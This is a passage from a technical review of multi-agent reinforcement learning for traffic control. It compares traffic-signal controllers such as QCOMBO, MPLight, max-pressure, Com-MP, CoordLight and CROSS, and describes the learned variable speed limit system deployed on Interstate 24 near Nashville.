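where kⁿ is a weight that is larger for well-connected intersections. Suppose two signals have equal weights of 0.5 and local estimates of −6 and −20, which average −13, while the global estimate is −18. The penalty is ½ × 5² = 12.5, and training lowers the local estimates for these actions.

The clearest test had two signals on a main road carrying 700 vehicles an hour. The left signal's side street carried 10 vehicles an hour and the right signal's about 600. The left signal does best for itself by keeping the main road green, but this floods the right signal. Independent deep Q-learning learned this selfish policy, while QCOMBO learned to stop main-road traffic at the left signal from time to time.

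The table gives the average queue after training, with the standard deviation over five runs in brackets.

| Method | Training | Four signals, even traffic | Two signals, uneven traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| QCOMBO | Joint and separate | 1.8 (0.05) | 1.1 (1.0) |
| COMA | Joint, centralised critic | 2.1 (0.3) | 7.7 (8.5) |
| VDN | Joint, sum of local values | 38.1 (29.1) | 10.3 (15.1) |
| QMIX | Joint, flexible mix of local values | 25.1 (32.1) | 16.9 (19.1) |
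| Independent deep Q-learning | Separate | 23.9 (25.0) | 29.8 (23.0) |
| Random switching | None | 26.6 (0.0) | 25.2 (7.8) |

With uneven traffic, all four jointly trained methods had shorter average queues than independent learning, as expected when one signal's choice harms another. With even traffic, joint training had no consistent advantage. VDN did worse than both independent learning and random switching. Zhang and colleagues suggest that QMIX failed because its mixing network is hard to keep stable, which would be a problem with QMIX and not with joint training in general.

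*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (Ong, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) aims to compare centralised, decentralised and hybrid approaches on real networks in the Chinese cities of Jinan, with 12 signals, and Hangzhou, with 16. Its method is built on VDN, which trains all signals on a shared reward but assumes the same additive form as Zhou and colleagues' proof. The method adds a network that predicts the next traffic state, to make up for measurements that arrive one step late, and a recurrent network that gives each signal a memory of past observations.

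This method beat both plain VDN and independent Q-learning with memory in Hangzhou, but only matched VDN in Jinan. It differs from VDN in its prediction and memory, both of which work with any training arrangement. The gain in Hangzhou is therefore evidence that anticipating traffic helps, but it does not show which arrangement is best. All three methods let each signal choose its own action, so the comparison does not include a central controller like the one the Shenzhen group proposes.

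### How far to trust these comparisons

Tuning often makes a bigger difference than the choice of arrangement. Zhou and colleagues trained one of their multi-agent methods twice, once with their own settings and once with all the settings of Rainbow, an earlier algorithm. An average of 2.4 vehicles were stopped with their own settings and 11.6 with Rainbow's. If they had tuned only one side of the comparison, either side could have come out ahead.

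Rezaali and colleagues gave every model the same network size and training settings, but those settings affected the models differently. Each network's memory holds 50,000 decisions. A signal makes between 1,000 and 3,600 decisions in a five-hour episode, so the memory of a separately trained signal covers 14 to 50 episodes, while a region of seven signals would fill it in 2 to 7. The separate networks therefore learned from much older experience, which probably made non-stationarity worse for them. RegionWide also had an advantage because the researchers automatically tuned the weights in its reward, but not in the others'. They repeatedly ran pairs of episodes with slightly different weights and moved towards the weights that performed better.

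Pooling also gives a shared network more examples than a separate one gets from the same simulation. This helps when data are scarce, but in a simulator the advantage may disappear if the separate networks train for longer. MADT's lead over MAPPO and CoLight may also disappear if those two methods train for longer.

The number of training runs matters even more. Rezaali and colleagues tested each controller ten times with different random traffic, but they do not report training any of them more than once. Their standard deviations therefore measure variation in traffic but not in training, which can be large. Across Zhang and colleagues' five runs, one method had an average queue of 24 with a standard deviation of 25, roughly what would happen if three runs ended with a queue of 2 and two with a queue of 57. A study that trained only once would then report the method either as being as good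 as QCOMBO or as a complete failure. The collapse of separate networks in W4 may likewise be the result of one unlucky training run. OneHop's lead in light traffic is more reliable because it is large and appears in all three patterns, though it still rests on one set of trained networks.

In Zhou and colleagues' results, the standard deviation of queueing time is 0.00 for all eight multi-agent controllers and between 0.4 and 1.3 seconds for the four single-agent ones. A difference this consistent suggests that the researchers calculated the two sets of figures differently, so it isn't good evidence that multi-agent control is steadier.

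In *Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Applied to Multi-intersection Traffic Signal Control*, Ault and Sharon similarly find the field's results for single intersections compelling but its success with cooperative control of several intersections limited. They consider this surprising because ordinary green waves already show that coordination can greatly reduce congestion.

Small test grids are another reason for doubt. In a five-by-five grid, only 9 of the 25 intersections have neighbours on all four sides, compared with 169 of 225 in a 15-by-15 grid. Most cars can also leave the smaller grid after a few junctions. Zhou and colleagues tested their method on a 15-by-15 grid, but the larger test was also easier. The number of stopped vehicles per signal fell from 0.09 to 0.06, which they attributed to fewer vehicles around each intersection. Zhang and colleagues trained a policy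 on four signals and ran it unchanged on 36. It did almost as well as in training and sometimes earned more reward than a policy trained on all 36. Copying a policy from a small network may therefore work better than training on a large one, at least when each signal needs only local data.

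## One network copied to thousands of signals

The QCOMBO policy, trained on four signals, ran on 36 without retraining. A year later, *Toward A Thousand Lights* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2020) presented MPLight, a system that used parameter sharing to run copies of one network on 2,510 simulated signals in Manhattan. Every ten seconds, each copy takes in its signal's current phase and the state of up to 12 traffic movements (such as northbound cars turning left), and picks one of eight phases.

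Deep Q-learning trains the network on the pooled experience of all the signals. Each signal makes 180 decisions in a half-hour run, so 2,510 signals produce about 450,000 examples. The road map came from OpenStreetMap, and the traffic came from taxi records scaled up to about 25,000 cars an hour.

| Controller | Average travel time (s) | Completed trips |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed timing | 974 | 1,940 |
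| Max-pressure, a rule without learning | 498 | 2,143 |
| GCN, a graph network covering several intersections | 653 | 5,045 |
| PressLight, an earlier learner that uses pressure | 600 | 3,447 |
| FRAP, the network design inside MPLight, without pressure | 513 | 6,346 |
| MPLight | 473 | 6,932 |

Two other learned methods that coordinate neighbouring signals could not run at this size. Max-pressure had the second-lowest average travel time but completed less than a third as many trips as MPLight. This is hard to explain unless the average leaves out many delayed cars, so completed trips are probably the better measure here.

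### Pressure at one intersection

The pressure of an intersection is the absolute difference between the number of cars queueing on the lanes that enter it and the number queueing on the lanes that leave it. In an example from Chen and colleagues, 3, 2, 6 and 1 cars wait on the four approaches, and 3, 0, 1 and 0 wait on the four roads leading away, held up by the next signals. The pressure is 12 − 4 = 8, and the signal's reward is −8.

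A road that leads away from one signal is an approach to the next, so this reward takes some of the neighbours' traffic into account. Suppose a signal has 12 cars on its approaches and 4 on the roads leading away, which is a pressure of 8. It releases eight cars, and all eight stop at the next lights. It now has 4 cars on its approaches and 12 on the roads leading away, so the pressure is still 8 and the reward has not improved. A reward based only on the queues on the signal's own approaches would have improved by 8, although the same cars were now queuing at its neighbours.

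But pressure measures imbalance, not the amount of traffic, so an intersection with 30 cars waiting on each side has a pressure of 0, the same as an empty one.

In Manhattan, adding pressure to the observations and reward reduced travel time by 8% for both FRAP and PressLight, and by 1% for the graph network.

### The max-pressure rule

MPLight takes the idea of pressure from a rule that involves no learning. *Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Timing* (Levin, 2023) traces the rule to 1990 work by Tassiulas and Ephremides on sending data packets through communications networks. Researchers adapted it to networks of traffic signals in 2012 and 2013.

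The rule gives each movement, from road i to road j, a weight:

w(i, j) = x(i, j) − Σ p(j, k) x(j, k).

Here x(i, j) is the number of cars on road i that will turn into road j, and p(j, k) is the average share of cars on road j that go on to road k. The sum is over every road k that cars can take from j. The signal multiplies each weight by the number of cars per hour that the movement can carry on green, adds up the results for each phase, and gives green to the phase with the highest total.

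Suppose 12 cars on a main road want to go straight on. On the next road, 10 cars are waiting to go straight and 5 to turn, and on average 80% of cars there go straight and 20% turn. The weight is 12 − (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5) = 3. A side street has 6 cars, but the road ahead of them is empty, so its weight is 6. If both movements can carry the same flow, the side street gets the green light.

### Why a local rule can manage a whole network

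Each signal needs data only from the roads that touch it, but the rule's guarantee covers the whole network. The proof uses the sum of the squared queue lengths across the network, so long queues count heavily.

In the example, releasing one car from the main road shortens a queue from 12 to 11 and lowers the score by 144 − 121 = 23. The car then joins a queue on the next road, which adds 21 to the score if it goes straight and 11 if it turns, or 19 on average, for a net fall of 4. Releasing a car from the side street lowers the score by 11 and adds 1, for a net fall of 10. In general, each released car lowers the score by 2w − 2 on average, so the phase with the highest total weight also reduces the score fastest.

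Each car's effect depends only on the queues next to the signal that released it, so the change in the whole network's score is a sum with one term per signal, plus a bounded error. A central computer that maximised this sum would pick the same phases that the signals pick on their own. Zhou and colleagues' proof uses a similar sum, but that sum does not hold in general because it covers all future rewards, whereas this one covers only the next step.

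Levin calls a network strongly stable if the average number of vehicles in it stays bounded over the long run. This means that cars leave as fast as they arrive. The proof shows that the expected change in the score at each step is at most

K − ε × (number of cars in the network),

where K and ε are positive constants. With made-up values of K = 500 and ε = 2, the score falls on average whenever more than 250 cars are present, so the queues cannot keep growing.

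The second term comes from comparing max-pressure with a signal plan that serves every movement slightly faster than cars arrive. Under such a plan, the score falls when queues are long. Max-pressure picks the phase that reduces the score most at every step, so it does at least as well. It therefore stabilises any demand that some signal plan could serve with capacity to spare.

Suppose two conflicting movements can each carry 1,800 cars an hour on a continuous green. No controller can serve a total demand above 1,800. If 1,000 cars an hour arrive on one road and 700 on the other, equal greens let through up to 900 from each, and the first queue grows by 100 cars an hour. Giving the first road 57% of the green would stop the growth, but an engineer would need to know the demand to choose that figure. Max-pressure needs no forecast, because a road's weight rises as its queue grows.

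Other local rules lack this guarantee. Kouvelas, Lioris and colleagues (2014), in *Maximum pressure controller for stabilizing queues in signalized arterial networks*, cite proofs that neither priority service nor fully actuated control stabilises queues on arterial roads. *Decentralized Signal Control for Urban Road Networks* (2013) warns that signals without central control may interact in ways that make the network unstable.

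### What the guarantee leaves out

Stability means that queues stay bounded, so a network with 50 cars waiting on average and one with 5,000 can both be stable. A central controller cannot serve more demand than max-pressure control can in this model, but it could still reduce delay, for example with green waves.

The original proofs also assume a simplified road, where cars cross each link in one time step, a link has room for any number of cars, and each turning movement has its own lane. They assume that arrivals and turning shares vary randomly around fixed averages. According to Levin, it was unknown in 2023 whether the guarantee holds in realistic traffic, although simulations mostly favoured the rule and Li and Jabari had derived similar properties in 2019 from a more realistic model of traffic flow.

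Getting the data is another difficulty. *Back-pressure traffic signal control* (2014) objects to the strong assumption that a controller has the turning rates and a separate queue count for each movement. Kouvelas and colleagues account for limited road space by dividing each queue by the number of cars its road can hold. Ten cars count as 0.5 on a road with room for 20 and as 0.2 on a road with room for 50, so the shorter road gets priority.

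### A learned policy that keeps the guarantee

The proof does not cover MPLight. Its reward resembles the quantity in the proof, but its network can choose any phase. Zhu and Tan (2026) give learning a smaller role in *Stability-Preserving Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneity-Aware Composite Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control*. Their system, Com-MP, contains two max-pressure controllers, and a learned network only sets how much weight each one gets.

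The first controller uses roadside detectors and measures congestion by the number of cars per metre of road. The second uses connected vehicles, which report their own movements. It divides the time each vehicle has spent on the road by the time that vehicle would take with no traffic, then adds up the results.

Every 15 seconds, the network at each intersection chooses a weight of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 for the travel-time controller, and the queue controller gets the rest. A formula rescales each controller's scores to between 0 and 1 and averages them with these weights. The phase with the highest result gets the green light. No phase may stay red for more than 180 seconds.

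Suppose the queue controller scores three phases 1, 0.6 and 0, while the travel-time controller scores them 0, 0.9 and 1. A weight of 0 or 0.25 on the travel-time controller selects the first phase, 0.5 or 0.75 selects the second, and 1 selects the third. Combining the scores can therefore select a phase that neither controller ranks first. Several weights can select the same phase, so the training method adds up their probabilities and treats them as one choice.

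This is centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE). All the intersections share one neural network, and a centralised critic uses summary data from the whole road network.

Zhu and Tan prove that Com-MP keeps the road network stable for any demand that some permitted controller could serve with a margin, whatever weights the neural network outputs. The guarantee holds even if the neural network is untrained. In their model, roads hold a limited number of cars, so only the queues waiting to enter the road network can grow without limit, and both controllers count those queues the same way. Bad weights can do only limited harm at each step, while the effect of an entry queue grows with its length and eventually outweighs that harm.

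The proof requires constant average demand, and turning shares must be available at each decision. It also assumes that a movement that keeps getting green will eventually discharge some cars, even when the road ahead is congested. This assumption rules out permanent gridlock, one of the failures a city would most want a guarantee against.

Zhu and Tan trained Com-MP on a simulated road network of 45 signals in Qinzhou, China. Demand varied between 11,000 and 15,000 cars an hour, and 20% to 40% of the cars were connected. They then ran the trained model on 28 signals in Lianyungang without retraining it.

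| Controller | Delay per car in Qinzhou (s) | Delay per car in Lianyungang (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Queue controller alone | 193.0 | 191.9 |
| Travel-time controller alone | 178.3 | 172.2 |
| Best fixed weight (0.75) | 175.2 | not tested |
| Com-MP trained in Qinzhou | 162.9 | 167.4 |
| Com-MP trained in Lianyungang | not tested | 163.4 |

The gain in Qinzhou was 7% over the best fixed weight. Throughput differed by only 0.3% between Com-MP and the queue controller, so learning reduced delay without noticeably increasing the amount of traffic served. This would be expected if every controller in the table already serves nearly all the demand.

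Com-MP was also less affected by bad detectors than the queue controller. When detectors on 30% of lanes missed half the cars instead of a tenth, delay rose from 193.5 to 220.5 seconds under the queue controller but only from 164.2 to 167.7 under Com-MP. The network gave more weight to travel times where more cars were connected and to queues where the roads were fuller. With many more connected cars, Com-MP's lead over the travel-time controller shrank from 8.6% to 2.9%.

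The study does not include a learned controller that picks phases directly, so it does not show whether the guarantee reduces performance or by how much.

### Simple learners on common ground

In 2020, learned controllers were hard to compare because each group used its own roads, sensors and settings. In 2021, Ault and Sharon published RESCO, a set of shared test networks with implementations of the leading methods. They found that earlier algorithms performed less well when the assumptions about sensors changed or the intersections had less regular layouts.

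With realistic layouts and better sensors, independent deep Q-learning beat the previous best methods in many cases. A method designed for coordination could therefore do worse than signals that learned independently. The result predates most attention-based designs, but RESCO's road networks are still in use.

### CoordLight: paying attention to the neighbours

Zhang, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *CoordLight*, give each signal more information. For every incoming lane, it observes six numbers:

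- how many cars have stopped;
- how many are entering the lane;
- how many are leaving it;
- how many are moving;
- how far the first moving car is from the back of the queue;
- how many cars follow closely behind that car.

The last two help the signal anticipate how much the queue is about to grow. With 12 lanes, this comes to 72 numbers.

Each signal also receives the same data from its neighbours to the north, south, east and west. An attention layer weights the neighbours according to the traffic, and a recurrent layer adds memory. During training, each signal's critic also receives the neighbours' actions, so it can separate the effect of the signal's own choice from the effects of its neighbours' choices. Each signal needs a live link to its neighbours, although Zhang, Goel and colleagues call the method fully decentralised.

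The reward is minus the total number of cars queueing on the incoming and outgoing lanes. In the pressure example, 12 cars waited on the incoming lanes and 4 on the outgoing lanes, so the reward is −16. Passing eight cars to the neighbours leaves it at −16, so moving a queue along again doesn't increase the signal's reward. With 30 cars on each side, the reward is −60, whereas the pressure reward would be 0.

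The table shows average travel times in seconds in the CityFlow simulator. The New York network is by far the largest, with 196 signals.

| Controller | Jinan, heaviest traffic | Hangzhou, heavier traffic | New York, lighter traffic | New York, heavier traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed timing | 346 | 359 | 1,507 | 1,660 |
| Max-pressure | 274 | 349 | 1,180 | 1,536 |
| MPLight | 301 | 282 | 1,168 | 1,597 |
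| CoLight | 276 | 297 | 1,222 | 1,476 |
| SocialLight | 218 | 289 | 772 | 1,107 |
| CoordLight | 199 | 251 | 748 | 1,039 |

SocialLight, the strongest earlier method in most of these tests, estimates how much each signal contributes to traffic in its neighbourhood. CoordLight beat it by 2.5% to 13% across seven traffic patterns. On the lighter Hangzhou traffic, CoordLight only matched DenseLight, another learned method. Adding random errors with a standard deviation of up to 30 metres to the measured position of the first moving car lengthened trips by little more than 2%. The test did not add errors to the car counts.

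MPLight did worse than plain max-pressure on five of the seven patterns. In the 2020 study, it had beaten max-pressure by 13% to 35% on a four-by-four grid. The newer tests used different traffic and five-second phases instead of ten-second ones, so MPLight's advantage may depend on such settings.

### CROSS: one network with several specialists

CoordLight needed separate training for every traffic pattern on every network. In *CROSS*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) aimed for one controller that could be transferred between cities. Its signals receive no data from other signals. For each movement, a signal observes whether the light is green, and how many cars are stopped and how many are moving on the lanes before and after the intersection.

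The shared network contains six small sub-networks, called experts. It compares the current traffic with six learned patterns, and a router uses the result to activate two experts. Two signals with the same weights can therefore use different parts of the network. On a five-by-five grid, removing the pattern matching lengthened trips by about 20%, and removing the experts worsened performance more.

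Chen, Zhang and colleagues trained CROSS on three artificial road networks, two of them from RESCO. They then tested it in the SUMO simulator, without further training, on traffic recorded in Jinan and Hangzhou. GESA and Unicorn are earlier methods that also train one neural network for many kinds of intersection. The table gives the average duration of completed trips in seconds.

| Controller | Five-by-five grid (used in training) | Jinan, heaviest traffic | Hangzhou, heavier traffic |
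|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed timing | 711 | 462 | 507 |
| Max-pressure | 817 | 288 | 325 |
| GESA | 1,130 | 342 | 353 |
| Unicorn | 391 | 593 | 505 |
| CROSS | 344 | 314 | 356 |

CROSS was best on the grid, where arrivals averaged 122 cars a minute but surged to 752, and max-pressure did worse than fixed timing. Max-pressure was best on all five traffic patterns from Jinan and Hangzhou, where trips under CROSS took 7% to 10% longer, with two to three times as much delay. Chen, Zhang and colleagues attribute this to max-pressure having no learned behaviour that could stop working when the roads change.

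On the heaviest Jinan traffic, CoordLight performed 27% better than max-pressure after training on that traffic, while CROSS performed 9% worse than max-pressure without training on it. The simulators differed, but the results suggest that learned controllers do best on the roads and demand they trained on. Com-MP's performance fell only 2.4% when it was moved to a new city, probably because it still used the max-pressure formula to choose the phases.

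CROSS also has the simplest reward, which counts only queues within 50 metres on the signal's own approaches. A signal therefore gets the full reward for passing its queue to the next intersection, even though its observations include the outgoing queues. One signal learned this behaviour under independent learning in the two-signal QCOMBO test, and a copied network can learn it at every signal at once.

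### Adding a signal to the network

Each signal evaluates its own copy of the network once per decision, so doubling the number of signals doubles the total computation, whereas with MADT it would roughly quadruple. Each signal can run its copy in its roadside cabinet.

Copies also avoid the long-distance links of a central system. Kouvelas and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than 10% of intersections in the United States used adaptive signals, because detectors and communication were expensive and the benefits were uncertain. The copies still need detectors. Both MPLight and max-pressure need data on the queues on the roads leading away from an intersection, which end at the next one. A city must either place detectors there or connect each signal to its neighbours.

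When a city installs a new signal, engineers can load the existing weights onto it and leave the other signals unchanged. The new signal will still alter traffic nearby, so the copies around it may face conditions that were rare in training. The Shenzhen group's central agent would need a new network, because a 26th signal would change the size of its input matrix.

Intersections with unusual layouts are harder to add. Chen and colleagues warn that a policy for a major junction does not suit a junction with little traffic. They used FRAP because it learns how phases compete for green time, which is similar at every junction. MPLight fills the missing inputs at a T-junction with zeros but does not handle junctions with more than 12 movements. CROSS accepts up to 36 movements, along with the number, length and speed limits of the lanes. Com-MP's network outputs only a weight, so the formula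 can handle any set of phases.

The tests provide little evidence about irregular junctions. Zhang, Goel and colleagues describe all the intersections in Jinan and Hangzhou as regular, with four approaches of three lanes each, and leave mixed layouts to future work. Chen, Zhang and colleagues, however, describe the same two networks as structurally varied. The Lianyungang network is a better test because it has shared lanes, different sets of phases and approaches made up of several links. There, the copied Com-MP policy still had 12.8% less delay than the queue controller and 2.8% less than the travel-time controller.

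## Sixty-seven speed-limit gantries on Interstate 24

On 8 March 2024, copies of one learned network began setting speed limits on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee, whereas MPLight, CROSS and the other copied signal networks ran only in simulators. The motorway carries about 160,000 vehicles a day, and its rush hours are full of stop-and-go traffic. Along a 17-mile (27 km) stretch, 67 gantries display the speed limit, 34 for westbound traffic into Nashville and 33 for eastbound traffic. They stand about half a mile apart, and each can change its limit every 30 seconds.

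A group at Vanderbilt University built the controller. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the first field deployment of multi-agent reinforcement learning for variable speed limits. It replaced a hand-written rule that lowered the limits when traffic slowed, which the Tennessee Department of Transportation (TDOT) was using when it switched on the signs on 20 June 2023. A test of 100 automated cars had taken place on the same road in November 2022.

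### Five numbers in, one speed out

Each gantry is an agent, and every agent uses a copy of the same network. A copy receives five numbers:

- the average speed of traffic at its own radar sensor, which usually stands just downstream of the gantry;
- the occupancy there, meaning the share of the time that a vehicle is in front of the sensor;
- the average speed at the sensor of the next gantry upstream;
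- the occupancy at that sensor;
- the speed limit that the next gantry downstream has just chosen.

The network's output is one of five limits: 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph.

Because of the last input, the gantries have to choose in order, starting with the most downstream one, which assumes a limit of 70 beyond it. Each gantry passes its choice to the next one upstream, until the start of the controlled stretch. This order suits the task because the right limits upstream depend on the queue ahead. If the gantry at the tail of a queue shows 30, the three before it should show 60, 50 and 40, and each can work out its limit from that of its downstream neighbour.

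The Multi-Agent Transformer also makes agents choose in sequence, but a motorway, unlike a street grid, has a natural starting point for that sequence. Each gantry receives only its neighbour's choice instead of all the earlier ones, so its input stays at five numbers however long the road is.

The group set out the reward in an earlier paper. In Zhang, Quinones-Grueiro and colleagues (2023), in *MARVEL*, each agent's reward is a weighted sum:

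r = 0.2 × adaptability + 0.3 × safety + 0.5 × mobility.

- **Adaptability** is −10 when traffic at the gantry moves at 35 mph or less and the sign shows anything but 30. Otherwise it is 0.
- **Safety** depends on the next sign downstream. A drop of 10 mph between the two signs usually earns a bonus, while a larger drop costs 2 points for every 10 mph of the drop.
- **Mobility** rises with the measured speed v of the traffic, from 0 at a standstill to 1 at 70 mph, following (e^(v/70) − 1)/(e − 1).

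Suppose traffic at a gantry moves at 30 mph and the next sign downstream shows 30. If the agent shows 70, adaptability is −10, safety is −2 × 4 = −8 and mobility is 0.31, so the reward is −2 − 2.4 + 0.16 = −4.24. If it shows 30, adaptability and safety are 0 and the reward is 0.16.

The mobility term has the largest weight in the reward, but it depends on traffic speed rather than the posted limit. The group trained the agents with only 5% of simulated drivers obeying the signs, so an agent probably had little influence on this term. Most of the reward it could affect came from matching slow traffic and stepping the limits down smoothly. The reward therefore trains the network mainly to warn drivers, and much less to regulate how many cars reach a bottleneck.

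### Trained on seven miles, tested on seventeen

The training road was a simulated seven-mile stretch of westbound Interstate 24 with four lanes and 15 gantries. The eight gantries upstream of a busy slip road were agents, and the other seven always showed 70 mph. For the first hour, 1,850 cars an hour arrived in each lane, enough to cause a queue at the merge. The flow then halved so that the queue could clear. One training run took about 12.5 hours on a desktop computer.

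The group used MAPPO, so a centralised critic evaluated the agents' actions during training. They then ran the trained network unchanged on a simulation of the full 17 miles westbound, with 34 agents. They ran each controller ten times at each of three levels of driver obedience, with different random drivers.

The table gives the longest queue as a multiple of the longest queue with no speed control. The rule is a version of the one TDOT first used.

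| Drivers who obey | Hand-written rule | Learned, without a centralised critic | Learned, with a centralised critic and the mask described below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 5.8 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| 100% | 7.4 | 4.3 | 4.1 |

Queues were longer under every controller than with no control. In this simulator, a jammed merge keeps its full capacity, so slowing the arriving cars can't improve the flow. The controllers did make traffic smoother, scoring 0.14 to 0.21 on a measure of how much speeds varied along the road, compared with 0.41 to 0.43 without control.

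*MARVEL* highlights a 63.4% improvement in safety over no control and a 58.6% improvement in mobility over the rule. Both figures match the results at 50% driver compliance. At 5% compliance, the level the group expected on the real road, the improvements are 58% and 14%.

The centralised critic clearly changed the agents' behaviour. The version without it also had a shared network, but each agent's critic used only that agent's own observations. With 5% obedience, this version failed to show 30 in slow traffic 55 times per run, compared with 20 for the version with a centralised critic. It often left the signs at 70 beside a queue, which explains its rougher traffic and its shorter queue at that level of obedience. The ten runs varied the drivers but not the training, so this comparison has the same weakness as Rezaali and colleagues' results for signals.

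### From the network to the sign

A controller must never break the road's legal limits, but a reward only discourages bad choices. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes four measures that enforce these limits.

**Action masking** enforces the step-down rule. The US manual on traffic signs allows a drop of at most 10 mph between neighbouring gantries that are slowing traffic down, so drivers may pass 70, 60, 50 but not 70, 50, 30. Before choosing a gantry's limit, the software removes every option more than 10 mph above the limit on the next sign downstream. Suppose that sign shows 40, and the network assigns probabilities of 5%, 10%, 25%, 20% and 40% to limits of 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70. The mask removes 60 and 70, and rescaling the rest to total 100% gives 12.5% for 30, 25% for 40 and 62.5%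 for 50. The rule doesn't restrict increases, so a sign showing 30 may stand just before one showing 70.

Simulated agents without the mask broke the rule up to twice per run on average, and the mask removed these errors with almost no effect on queues or smoothness.

**Speed matching** keeps the signs close to the real speed of traffic, because the traffic centre wants to be able to explain them to drivers. It changes the network's choice only when that choice is 30 or 70 mph. If the network picks 70 on a crowded stretch where cars move at 46, the software rounds the measured speed up and shows 50. If it picks 30 where cars move at 47, the sign also shows 50, unless the next sign shows 30 and the step-down rule limits it to 40. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement prevents more unusual schemes for dissolving waves of braking.

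Most of the road has a maximum speed limit of 70 mph, but some stretches have 65 or 55, and operators can set a lower maximum for roadworks. If the network picks 70 at a gantry with a maximum of 55, the sign shows 55. This allows the network to treat all gantries alike despite their different maximums.

**Removal of bounces** prevents a single sign from raising the speed limit just before drivers have to slow down again. If three consecutive signs would show 30, 60, 50, the software replaces the 60 with the higher of its two neighbours, giving 30, 50, 50. The 2024 paper specifies the lower neighbour instead, which would give 30, 30, 50. A longer bounce, such as 30, 60, 50, 40, may remain.

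The made-up example below lists six gantries in the order drivers pass them, with a queue at gantry D. The software works from the bottom row up.

| Gantry | Traffic speed (mph) | Choices the mask allows | Network's choice | Sign shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 68 | 30 to 60 | 60 | 60 |
| B | 66 | 30 to 50 | 50 | 50 |
| C | 55 | 30 to 40 | 40 | 40 |
| D | 24 | 30 to 60 | 30 | 30 |
| E | 46, crowded | 30 to 70 | 70 | 50 (speed matching) |
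| F | 64 | 30 to 70 | 70 | 55 (maximum limit) |

Gantry A has fast traffic in front of it and receives no information about D, but it shows 60 because the step-down rule passes the warning back one gantry at a time. A limit of 30 affects at most three gantries upstream, so a queue ten miles ahead does not change the limit a driver sees.

The mask uses the speeds chosen before the maximum limits apply. At gantry F, for example, it uses 70 mph although the sign shows 55. By these formulas, an uncrowded gantry just before F could show 70, and the traffic centre's own check would have to detect this 15 mph drop.

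### Local decisions in one program

No gantry has its own controller. The radar readings go to the traffic management centre, whose software, SmartWay CS, passes them to a separate program called the Artificial Intelligence Decision Support System (AI-DSS). The AI-DSS runs the network once for each gantry, applies the four measures and sends the limits back. SmartWay CS checks that they break no constraints and posts them on the signs. The arrangement is therefore mixed, and the four questions from the start of this report separate its parts:

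| Question | On Interstate 24 |
|---|---|
| What information does training use? | The critic uses data from the whole simulated road |
| What information does each decision use? | Two nearby sensors and one neighbour's choice |
| Where does the computation happen? | In one program connected to the traffic centre |
| May the agents act differently? | Gantries may, but all lanes under one gantry show the same speed |

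Amato objects that choosing in sequence needs central execution or constant communication. This matters little here, because the neighbour's choice is a number passed within one program. Updates are also simple. By December 2024 the group had put out 16 software releases without any work on the gantries themselves. Before each release, they ran the new version on live sensor data for about a month without letting it control the signs, then tested it with the traffic centre's software.

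The centre already has data from every sensor, and the Shenzhen group considers a single agent "imperative" in that situation. But splitting the decisions let the Vanderbilt group train on eight gantries and run on 67. A single agent that set all 34 westbound signs would have needed either a full-length training road or a network designed to handle any number of gantries.

TDOT chooses to require one speed across all lanes, though the signs could show a different speed for each. Each agent therefore sets the same limit for four or five lanes of drivers. Gu and Han (2025), in *Evaluating the Impacts of I-24 Smart Corridor Strategies*, found that drivers in the fast lane obeyed least and those in the slow lane most, and that morning drivers heading into Nashville obeyed less than afternoon drivers heading home. Most of their data predates the learned policy. In NewsChannel 5's *Electronic signs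 go live on I-24 Smart Corridor*, a TDOT official said drivers who ignore the limits can get a ticket, but Gu and Han still recommend more enforcement.

### How often the network's choice stood

Between 8 March and 8 September 2024, the system made 34,032,683 decisions. The total mostly reflects how often the system decides, since 67 gantries deciding every 30 seconds make 192,960 decisions a day. Many of those decisions only keep a sign at 70 mph in the middle of the night.

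The table gives the share of decisions in which the network's choice reached the sign unchanged, and the share that each safety guard altered.

| Gantries and period | Network's choice stood | Speed matching | Maximum limit | Bounce removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All westbound | 81.3% | 1.8% | 16.1% | 0.8% |
| All eastbound | 87.4% | 2.6% | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| Westbound, 70 mph maximum | 98.4% | 1.3% | 0% | 0.3% |
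| Eastbound, 70 mph maximum | 97.6% | 2.1% | 0% | 0.3% |
| Westbound, 70 mph maximum, peak hours | 93.0% | 5.2% | 0% | 1.8% |
| Eastbound, 70 mph maximum, peak hours | 86.5% | 11.7% | 0% | 1.8% |

Zhang and colleagues emphasise the 98%. The lower figure of 81% is little cause for concern, because nearly all of the difference comes from signs with a maximum below 70. In free-flowing traffic, the network picks 70 and these signs show 55 or 65. The peak-hour rows matter more, because traffic was then busy enough for the signs to make a difference, and the guards changed about one in seven eastbound decisions.

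These figures also count choices made under the mask as the network's own. They do not show how often the network preferred an illegal limit before the mask removed it, so the 98% reflects how rarely the later guards had to act and does not measure how well the network learned the rules.

The 2024 paper also compared simulated sensor readings with real ones using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one set of values must shift to match another. Simulated readings differed from real ones more than real readings differed from day to day. The group took the high share of unchanged decisions as evidence that the policy works despite this mismatch. That evidence is weak because a limit can satisfy every guard and still be a poor choice.

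### Warnings that came in time

The best evidence for the learned policy itself comes from a comparison with the old rule on the same traffic. Along 4.2 miles of the corridor, 276 cameras record the path of every vehicle. Zhang and colleagues used the camera data from 15 weekday mornings in June 2024 to trace virtual cars past seven westbound gantries. Whenever a car fell below 30 mph between two gantries, they checked whether the last sign it passed had shown 30. For example, if a car passed a sign showing 50 and then met traffic moving at 10 mph, they counted a missed warning.

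While the learned policy controlled the signs, the rule ran in the background on the same radar data.

| Controller | Input data | Correct warnings | False warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Radar | 74.4% | 1.7% |
| Learned policy | Radar | 88.6% | 1.6% |
| Learned policy | Cameras, averaged over lanes | 94.0% | 0.8% |
| Learned policy, separate limit for each lane | Cameras, lane by lane | 96.1% | 1.6% |

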